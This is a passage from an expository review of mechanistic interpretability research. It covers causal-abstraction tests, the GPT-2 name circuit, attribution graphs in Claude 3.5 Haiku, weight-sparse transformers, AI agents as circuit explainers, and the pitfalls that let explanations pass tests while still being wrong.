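Here L is the network, H is the program and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω finds the matching intervention on the program, and τ translates the network's state into the program's variables. So intervening on the network and translating the result should give the same values as making the matching intervention on the program. Geiger and colleagues consider this necessary for saying that a network implements a program, but leave open whether it is enough.

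In MIB, the carry variable did not fit Llama 3.1 8B very well. With the best method, the network agreed with the program on 54% of pairs on average across layers, and on 65% in the best layer. A variable for the position of the right answer in simple multiple-choice questions fit better, with 77% agreement on average and 91% in the best layer. The best method learns directions by training them to make the network agree with the program. When Mueller and colleagues instead selected from existing features, those from sparse autoencoders were no better overall than single neurons.

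A low score may only mean that researchers matched the variable to the wrong features, a limitation of early work of this kind that Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges. A high score can also mislead if researchers look for features with a very flexible function. In the competition, one team used non-linear functions and raised the average score for the variable "country a city is in" from 58% to 70% in Llama 3.1 8B. Arad and colleagues warn that such a function might learn the variable itself when the network does not contain it. With no limit on the function's flexibility, researchers can match almost any program to almost any network.

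### Checking every step

A test that compares only final answers can also miss a mistake in the middle of an explanation. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) also treat the explanation as a program, with one step for each stage of the network, and they propose four axioms that apply at each step. A function α maps a stage's activations to the program's symbols, such as "true" or "false", and a function γ maps symbols to activations.

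For an input x, let Nᵢ(x) be the network's activations after stage i and Hᵢ(x) the program's state at the same point. Let hᵢ be step i of the program alone and Rᵢ the rest of the network after stage i. Each of these equations must hold on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs:

1. αᵢ(Nᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(x). The program, run from the beginning, reaches the same state as the network.
2. αᵢ(Nᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Nᵢ₋₁(x))). A single step of the program, starting from the network's own state, gives the right next state.
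3. N(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(x))). The network gives the same final answer if the program does everything up to stage i.
4. N(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Nᵢ₋₁(x))))). The network gives the same final answer if the program does stage i only.

The second axiom does not make the first redundant, because errors can accumulate. Ten steps that are each wrong on 1% of inputs could together be wrong on 10%.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula such as "(a or b) and (b or not c)" true. The formulas had ten bracketed clauses and up to five variables, and the network was right 99.76% of the time.

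According to the explanation, the first layer collects the two symbols in each bracket. The second layer then evaluates the formula under the 32 possible ways to assign true or false to its variables. Each of this layer's 34 relevant neurons responds to formulas that certain assignments make true. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the network classifies the formula as having a solution.

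The researchers described the neurons in two ways. The simpler one lists choices for each neuron and predicts that the neuron will be active if any of them works. The other uses decision trees, which also allow for choices that make a neuron less active. The table gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for ε, as a percentage.

| How often the explanation fails at the neurons | Simple lists | Decision trees |
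|---|---|---|
| It predicts the wrong pattern of active neurons | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| The final answer changes when the program replaces everything up to the neurons | 0.29% | 1.28% |
| The same, without amplification | 13.5% | 24.9% |

The simple lists describe the neurons much less accurately but preserve the answer slightly better, so someone who tested only final answers would prefer them.

The last row shows how much the result depends on γ. When the program marks a neuron as active, γ sets its activation to 2, far above the 0.5 that α requires. This amplification makes the later stages respond reliably, and without it the explanation fails far more often.

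The result can also depend on what counts as a match. For the first layer, if "a or b" and "b or a" count as the same, the program agrees with the network on all 80,000 test formulas, which puts ε below 0.004%. If the order must match too, ε rises to 85%. Palumbo and colleagues defend ignoring the order, since the second layer hardly responds to it.

In another test, a published explanation of a network that does modular addition matched the network perfectly when two intermediate states counted as equal if both led to the same later results. It failed on every input when the numbers in the second stage were instead rounded to one decimal place.

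### Four requirements for an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to match a network at every step. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate states match the network's activations at each layer, and "behaviourally faithful" if its outputs match the network's.

Interventions can also be used to define a mechanistic explanation. The field still had no shared definition in April 2026, though *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* points to a recent proposal by Geiger and others for a causal one. Many researchers informally assume that activations encode features, that layers combine features in circuits, and that the circuits together carry out algorithms that people can at least partly understand.

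Ayonrinde and Jaburi have four requirements:

- **Model-level.** The explanation is about the neural network itself. A chatbot also includes a method for choosing words from the network's probabilities, and perhaps search tools or several networks. An explanation based on the reasoning that the chatbot writes out is about this larger system.
- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist in the network. Researchers sometimes invent a quantity, such as the "efficiency" of a circuit, because it makes behaviour easier to think about. That can be useful, but it does not meet this requirement.
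- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows causes from the input to the output and leaves no gaps.
- **Falsifiable.** Some possible result would count against it. "The network understands numbers" rules out very little, whereas "ablating this head will halve the network's accuracy on sums with a carry" could easily turn out to be false.

The 2-SAT explanation meets these requirements reasonably well, though it is wrong about some neurons on nearly a fifth of formulas. Whether that is good enough depends on what the explanation is used for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that researchers can judge an explanation only at a chosen level of precision, and that someone who needs guarantees about a safety-critical system should demand a closer match than someone who wants to steer a model roughly.

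### New inputs and hand-built networks

Some mistakes show up only when researchers choose inputs on which two explanations disagree. In Redwood's first explanation of the parenthesis network, two heads checked only whether a string had as many opening as closing parentheses. This explanation scored 88% under causal scrubbing, and the score alone didn't reveal a mistake. But if the explanation were right, the heads would accept a string like `)(()`, and both tended to push the network towards calling such strings unbalanced. When the researchers added to the explanation a check that the first parenthesis is an opening one, the score rose to 93%.

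Researchers can also check predictions from the explanation of the largest-number networks. They can use the attention table to list pairs of neighbouring numbers whose scores are too close together, then run the network on one copy of the larger number and three of the smaller.

The author who regretted his confidence in causal scrubbing came to favour practical tests like this. He suggested asking whether an explanation helps people build inputs that fool the network, or tell apart two mechanisms it might be using.

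A more demanding test is to set a network's weights by hand so that it follows the explanation, and see whether it behaves like the original. The artificial curve detectors passed such a test, and researchers have also built small recurrent networks this way. Even if the hand-built network behaves like the trained one, the trained one may work differently.

An example from Geiger and colleagues shows the difference. The task is to determine whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. The obvious program compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. In a network with hand-set weights, one neuron subtracts the second object in a pair from the first, another subtracts the first from the second, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The objects are the same exactly when the two neurons have the same output, so together these neurons correspond to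 one variable in the program.

Geiger and others had earlier examined a network that learned the task through training. They could not match the program's variables to any groups of neurons, but they found the same program when they rotated the activation space and looked along the new directions.

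## Explaining the behaviour of large language models

Researchers need to come up with an explanation before they can test it with interventions. For a language model, they usually pick one narrow behaviour, look for the parts of the model that affect it, and try to work out what each part does.

### The name circuit in GPT-2 Small

The best-known early attempt at such an explanation is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It explains how GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, completes sentences such as "After Mary and John reached the station, John handed a ticket to" with "Mary". The explanation involves 26 of the model's 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers).

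Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output. They used a version of activation patching called path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along a chosen route, such as the route straight to the logits. Once they knew which heads affected the logits, they looked for the heads that affected those heads, and so on. Read forwards, the circuit works like this:

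1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and add the information that this name has occurred before, and where.
2. Induction heads, like those in Redwood's two-layer model, supply similar information by a detour. They attend from the second "John" to the word after the first, which previous-token heads have marked.
3. At the last word, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. Their output reduces the attention that later heads pay to "John".
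4. Name-mover heads, also at the last word, attend mostly to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The evidence for the last step is quite direct. When Wang and colleagues passed names through the copying weights of the three name movers, the same name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the early heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name (for example, that it is the fourth word), not the name itself. Giving the later heads a false position did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much.

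Two further groups of heads complicate this explanation. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, possibly to keep the model from being too confident. Wang and colleagues discovered backup name movers when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because these other heads had taken over the copying.

With the rest of the model's heads ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the model's average logit difference of 3.56. It did worse on completeness. When random heads or whole groups of heads were removed from both the circuit and the model, their logit differences stayed close, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal left them up to 3.09 apart. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference. The average score alone would therefore have favoured it over the full circuit,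 although it was more obviously incomplete.

If the explanation is right that the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence like "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John a third time instead did not cause this increase. They admit that someone could have found these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

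### Later checks on the name circuit

Wang and colleagues counted the model as right if it gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John", which it did in 99.3% of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because it also counts an answer as wrong when a third word has the highest logit. The circuit explains how the model chooses between the two names, which is only part of completing the sentence.

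The 87% score also depends on how the test is run. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in the design of an ablation experiment, such as whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, and what to replace them with. The seven earlier studies it compares each used a different combination. Wang and colleagues, for example, described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads. Miller and colleagues found that seemingly insignificant changes to these choices often shift a circuit's score considerably.

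The circuit can do the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that it clearly outperformed the full model on variants of the sentences, including one that also repeats the right name. In the full model, an S-inhibition head can receive information from many words. The test of the circuit cuts off all of them except the second "John", which is always the wrong answer, so the head suppresses the wrong name every time. The difference doesn't show in the original sentences, where John is the only repeated name.

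The original account was also incomplete because it left out the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Wang and colleagues could ablate any one of them after the first layer without much harm to performance, but when they ablated them all, the model could no longer do the task.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a method that begins with the model's perceptrons. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on a single prompt and their effects on one another and on the answer. They applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

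**Replace.** The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLPs. Each of its features reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = σ(W_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = V_1→ℓ a₁ + V_2→ℓ a₂ + … + V_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the activation that enters the MLP at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the list of feature strengths, σ sets values below a threshold to zero, and ŷ_ℓ approximates the MLP's output. The W's and V's are tables of weights. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

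The transcoders imitate the MLPs imperfectly, so for the prompt under study the researchers add error nodes, which hold the difference between each MLP's real output and its transcoder's. They also fix each head's attention pattern at its values for that prompt. The resulting model reproduces the original model's output exactly, but only because the corrections force it to, and it may still compute that output differently from the original model.

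**Compute the effects.** With these things fixed, features affect one another linearly. The effect of feature s on feature t is

A_s→t = a_s × w_s→t

where a_s is the strength of s and w_s→t adds up the weights along all direct routes between them. If three features contribute 2, 3 and −1 to a fourth, its total before the threshold is 4. The researchers can therefore say exactly where a feature's activity came from, at least within the replacement.

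Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To find the important ones, the researchers rescale the sizes of the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1, then multiply along paths. If X supplies half the input to Y, and Y supplies 40% of the input to the answer's logit, that path gives X an influence of 0.2. Pruning the nodes with little influence typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%.

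A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues labelled the features and combined those that played the same role. For example, on a prompt that asks for an acronym, three features for different uses of the word "digital" matter only because the word starts with D, so the researchers grouped them. They did this by hand because no automatic method worked well enough.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to intervene on the original model. The researchers suppress a group of its features, often by reversing the sign of their activity, and check whether other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

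### Adding 36 and 59

Two-digit addition is a convenient case because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99 and see which ones activate a given feature. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows paths that work in parallel. Some features respond to the rough size of the two numbers and lead to a feature for sums near 92. Others respond to the last digits, including a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which activates features for sums that end in 5. The features for "near 92" and "ends in 5" together produce the answer, 95.

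The feature for the pair of digits may look like an unnecessary detour, but some step of this kind has to be there. A feature adds up its inputs before applying its threshold, so its total for x + y has the form u(x) + v(y) + c. It follows that

total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

A feature that adds a contribution from each input number and responds when the total is positive cannot detect only sums of 5. It would need positive totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made from the same four contributions, so at least one of them would also be positive, and the feature would respond to a sum of 4 or 6 as well. The model therefore has to recognise particular combinations of inputs before it can represent their sum.

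The results of the interventions largely matched the graph. Suppressing the features for a last digit disrupted the last-digit path and left the estimate of size mostly intact. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself. But suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, whereas the same logic would give 92. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact numbers.

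Researchers mislabelled features even when studying addition. Judging only by ordinary text, they thought a feature for "6 plus 9" represented any sum ending in 5, because a 5 so often came next. Nobody can run every possible input to check a feature related to, for example, refusing a harmful request.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a wider range of behaviour. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for Texas, which help produce the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also shows a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, which operates alongside the path through Texas. In about half of the rhyming poems the researchers examined, features for a possible rhyme were already active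 at the end of the previous line.

### How much the graphs leave out

Without error nodes, the replacement for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22%.

The error nodes make up for this, but they have no labels and no inputs, so any path traced back to one stops there. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the answer came from words in the prompt and 39% from error nodes. Unusual prompts can be much harder to trace. When the researchers disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and they could not trace why the model refused.

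Holding the attention fixed leaves a different gap in the explanation. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because of features active on option B, but not how it identified B as the right answer, since that happened in the attention layers. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have since added an account of attention in terms of pairs of features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* uses no replacement model and looks in the original model for the signals that make a head attend to a particular word. Transcoders may not be needed either. Ameisen and colleagues got better results with them than with plain neurons, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that small circuits exist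 among the neurons themselves.

In the parts the graph covers, a feature's calculated influence on another predicted the effect of ablating it in the original model fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the replacement model and the original point in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies build up over later layers.

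By their own rough judgement, Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" from attribution graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and they write that even in these cases the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The addition graph is therefore good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly in this way, but much weaker evidence about how it does anything else.

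### Networks with few non-zero weights

Another approach is to train a network to be easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models to predict Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and it is harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

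They then took 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it to a fixed standard while the rest of the model was held at its average activations. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicts code equally well. Ablating only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the model relies on it.

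One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron activates on any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where it determines the answer. This trace has no error nodes and includes the attention step.

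Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because the additional text dilutes the average. Both the circuit and the full model failed in this way, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence that circuits are useful than the example of sentences that repeated Mary's name, because the failure is harder to predict from the task alone.

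Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied closely because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a given number of weights, making more of them zero makes the model more readable but less capable. A larger model improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

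To get round this, they train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In a first test, they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test with colons at the end of a line of code had a weaker effect.

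*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually. This is not true of the dense models it tested, including the small language model Pythia-70m.

### Explanations written by AI agents

Spending a day on each circuit is too slow when a model has thousands of behaviours. Programs can already search for circuits, and researchers have begun to use AI agents for the remaining step, explaining what the parts do.

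*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests how often such explanations are right, using 84 small transformers whose circuits follow known programs for tasks such as counting and sorting. A language model agent received a circuit and five examples of the task. For each component, it made observations, proposed a role, tested the proposal with interventions, and tried again if the test failed. Finally, it chose one of five general labels for the component, described the component's role in words, and said what task the whole circuit performs.

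| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct general label | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Score for description of role (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The label scores overstate how well the agents did. Of the 163 components, 72 have the same label, so an agent that always chose it would score 44%. The descriptions are closer to what a researcher would want, and the best agent scored only 0.59 on them, with half marks for partly correct answers. Two language models graded the answers, and the lower grade counted. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger agents usually began with a sensible hypothesis but went wrong later, when their tests did not cover the whole claim, their code failed, or they left hypotheses unresolved.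 More recent models may well do better.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of the 10 components in a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B. GPT-5.4 got 6 right and 3 partly right. Llama 3 8B was not built to have a known answer, so the explanations were judged against other researchers' published analysis, which is a less secure standard.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show why in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, explained the components of six published circuits and seemed to do nearly as well as the human experts. But when the researchers asked the same model about the name circuit without any experiments, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. It could also guess a good part of another circuit from the task alone. The agent made some use of its experiments, since its accuracy dropped substantially when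 the researchers replaced more than 70% of each result with noise. However, it did no better than the same model given a fixed set of results in a single request.

The human answers were sometimes wrong too. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's answer differed. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

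Haklay and colleagues suggest a test that needs no human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The size of the change gives a distance between any two heads, and these distances give a score from −1 to 1 for how well a proposed grouping puts similar heads together. For the name circuit in GPT-2 Small, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. The test does not measure whether the descriptions of the groups are correct.

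### Full or partial understanding

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that results like these are roughly what one should expect, and that the field deserves less money and attention. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could replace the weights, the model would not have needed so many of them. A shorter explanation has to leave things out, starting with the unusual cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

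Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's disappointing results. A circuit analysis of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla took months, and the components it found performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after they performed worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. (Probing experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues gave similar results.) Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather rather than molecules, and use those patterns to control a model directly.

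The size of a large language model is a strong objection to explaining the whole model in a few pages, but a weaker objection to explaining one target property. For example, nine connections account for how a sparse model closes quotation marks, however many other weights it has. Limiting explanations to single properties is still a substantial concession, because researchers must know which properties to investigate, and it is hard to identify a rare failure before it happens.

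Gao and colleagues still hope to understand models almost fully. They would like to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, hoping that the same patterns recur in dense models, so that researchers would know what to look for. If that is too expensive, they suggest explaining a large model only on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception. They concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply, and that even with luck the circuits could be so large that only an AI system could make sense of them. The accuracy of AI agents would then matter a great deal.

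Other researchers accept partial explanations. Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope, which people value for the discoveries it makes possible even though it never shows the whole organism. They present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, but do not say how common those mechanisms are. On Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath also compare the study of AI models to biology, because nobody designed the mechanisms in AI models or living things. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* accepts the comparison and aims to add a counterpart to physics, in the form of laws for the average behaviour of networks during training. It replies to pessimists that researchers can measure every weight and activation in a network, so the difficulty is complexity and not hidden information. It adds that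 other sciences have found regularities in complex systems.

The biological view's modest claims are easier to defend but support fewer conclusions about a model's future behaviour. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) review evidence that language models contain both sophisticated mechanisms and crude shortcuts, and argue that this affects how far people can trust them. A researcher who finds the Texas features has found a real step in how Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches the answer "Austin". To know whether the model would still be right about a less famous city, they would also need to know which path it relies on for that city.

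## How an explanation can pass its tests and still be wrong

Claude 3.5 Haiku has more than one path to "Austin", so researchers learn little about the other path by experimenting on the one through Texas. Multiple paths are one reason an explanation can pass its tests and still be wrong. The tests also have weaknesses, as does the way researchers choose which results to report.

### Many explanations for one small network

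Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations of networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1.

They first ran every possible circuit on its own and kept those that always gave the right answer. Then they tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the labels fitted the activations from layer to layer. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

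They also worked in the other direction, starting from two of the 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement. For each formula, they looked for groups of neurons that behaved like its variables under interchange interventions. Both formulas fitted perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to match their variables to groups of neurons.

One reason for these numbers is that the same activations can support different labels. A neuron that adds the two inputs outputs 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if "on" means above 0.5, and AND if "on" means above 1.5. The labels of later neurons rule out some of these choices, but usually leave more than one.

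Redundancy is another reason. Suppose a network has four hidden neurons that compute the following, with negative values set to zero:

p = a + b, q = a + b − 1, r = a − b, s = b − a

The network's output is ½(p − 2q) + ½(r + s), and it answers 1 if the output is above ¼. The neurons p and q compute "at least one, but not both". Alone, they produce ½ when exactly one input is 1 and zero otherwise, which is enough for the right answer. The neurons r and s alone produce the same outputs by computing "a without b, or b without a". Someone who found only one pair would have a circuit that answers every input correctly, but would be wrong about how the whole network works. The completeness test would catch this mistake, because the network still works after researchers remove the pair they found.

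The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on various logic gates and increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

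These counts exaggerate how much the explanations conflict. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one useless connection, and Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations. But choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. Nobody can search a language model exhaustively, so it is unclear how far the problem extends to larger models.

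Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. This becomes a problem when the explanations lead to different predictions about new inputs or edits. Researchers can check for this by searching for a second explanation and testing the network where the two disagree.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Researchers using interchange interventions usually allow only linear mappings between a network's activations and a program's variables, so that each variable corresponds to a few directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it.

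The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and for each possible answer, every layer must have an activation that leads to it. The possible inputs must be countable, as all finite texts are, and the network must have enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Under these conditions, the mapping can act as a lookup table. In the earlier test of whether a language model carries a ten when it adds 17 and 25, the activation for 17 + 25 differs from that for every other sum, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the sum and assign it a carry of 1. It can assign 30 + 47 a carry of 0 in the same way. When researchers swap the carries and translate the result back into an activation, the mapping can supply one that makes the model answer 32 for 17 + 25. The model passes the test even if it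 has never represented a carry, because the mapping contains the whole calculation.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, their most flexible mapping reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% in a small network with random weights. In a trained network, non-linear mappings fitted the third layer as well as the earlier ones, but linear mappings fitted it much worse. The linear results alone might suggest that the variables are mainly in the earlier layers.

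The next experiment used the name sentences and Pythia, a family of language models, in versions with 31 million to 410 million weights. The program had one variable, which recorded whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. A non-linear mapping reached 100% accuracy in randomly weighted models of every size, which cannot do the task. In the largest model, the accuracy of linear mappings rose during training roughly in line with the model's own performance.

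This makes linear mappings look more trustworthy, but they can miss features that are not linear, such as the curve on which Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts. They also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even a linear mapping can learn part of the task.

Another proposal is to report a mapping's complexity along with its accuracy. Researchers who use probes have long debated how to weigh the two, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do it.

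Testing on unfamiliar inputs is more promising. The non-linear mapping scored poorly on test sentences that had no names in common with the training sentences. A lookup table fails such a test because it has no entries for the new names. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings only where there is reason to believe the features are linear, and do not offer a general rule.

### Patching a direction that the network does not use

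Linear mappings can mislead in another way. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe a network with one input x, three hidden neurons and one output. The weights into the hidden neurons are (1, 0, 1) and the weights out of them are (0, 2, 1). The hidden activations are therefore (x, 0, x), and the output is

0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

Only the third neuron carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

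Now suppose researchers patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two neurons. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and their strengths along v are 3.54 and 0.71. The patched activation is

(1, 0, 1) + (3.54 − 0.71)v = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. Patching the third neuron also gives 5, so the output alone suggests that v carries the input. In fact, the patch took the difference between the two inputs from the first neuron and used it to activate the second.

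Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. They took a multi-layer perceptron that contributes little to the name task and trained a direction in it to carry information about the order of the names. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the perceptron's output, patching reduced the logit difference by only 13.5%. Patching the entire perceptron slightly increased it.

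They also trained a direction in the residual stream, the vector to which every layer adds its output. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5% after a similar check, and it was 123.6% when they patched the entire vector.

Misleading directions are probably common in perceptrons. This perceptron has 3,072 neurons but writes to a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on later layers. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the perceptron's weights with random numbers.

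*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the check can also reject a good direction. The paper applies the check to the small network's third neuron, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check rejects the direction of the only neuron that carries the input.

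This result depends on whether the remainder is rescaled. A patch normally uses a direction of length 1, and the remainder is shorter. With rescaling, a direct calculation gives an output of 5, so the third neuron passes, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the problem worse. The misleading direction v also passes, because its remainder points the same way. Without rescaling, v gives 2.6 and looks slightly better than the third neuron. Neither version of the check therefore distinguishes good directions from bad ones in this network. More information is available to the check in GPT-2 Small, where the perceptron writes to 768 dimensions instead of one.

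Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2 Small. Patching the perceptron's direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues answer that three components that each halve the logit difference could together reverse the model's choice. But the two groups largely agree about where the information is. Wu and colleagues' own directions changed the answer as intended 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the perceptron.

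Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream and not relying on the final output alone. Researchers can also check whether any real input could produce the patched activation. In the small network, every real activation has the form (x, 0, x), which rules out (3, 2, 1). The method in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) is designed to avoid such activations by choosing subspaces that vary as independently of one another as possible, instead of those with the largest effect on the output.

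### Findings in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran, so some came out positive by chance.

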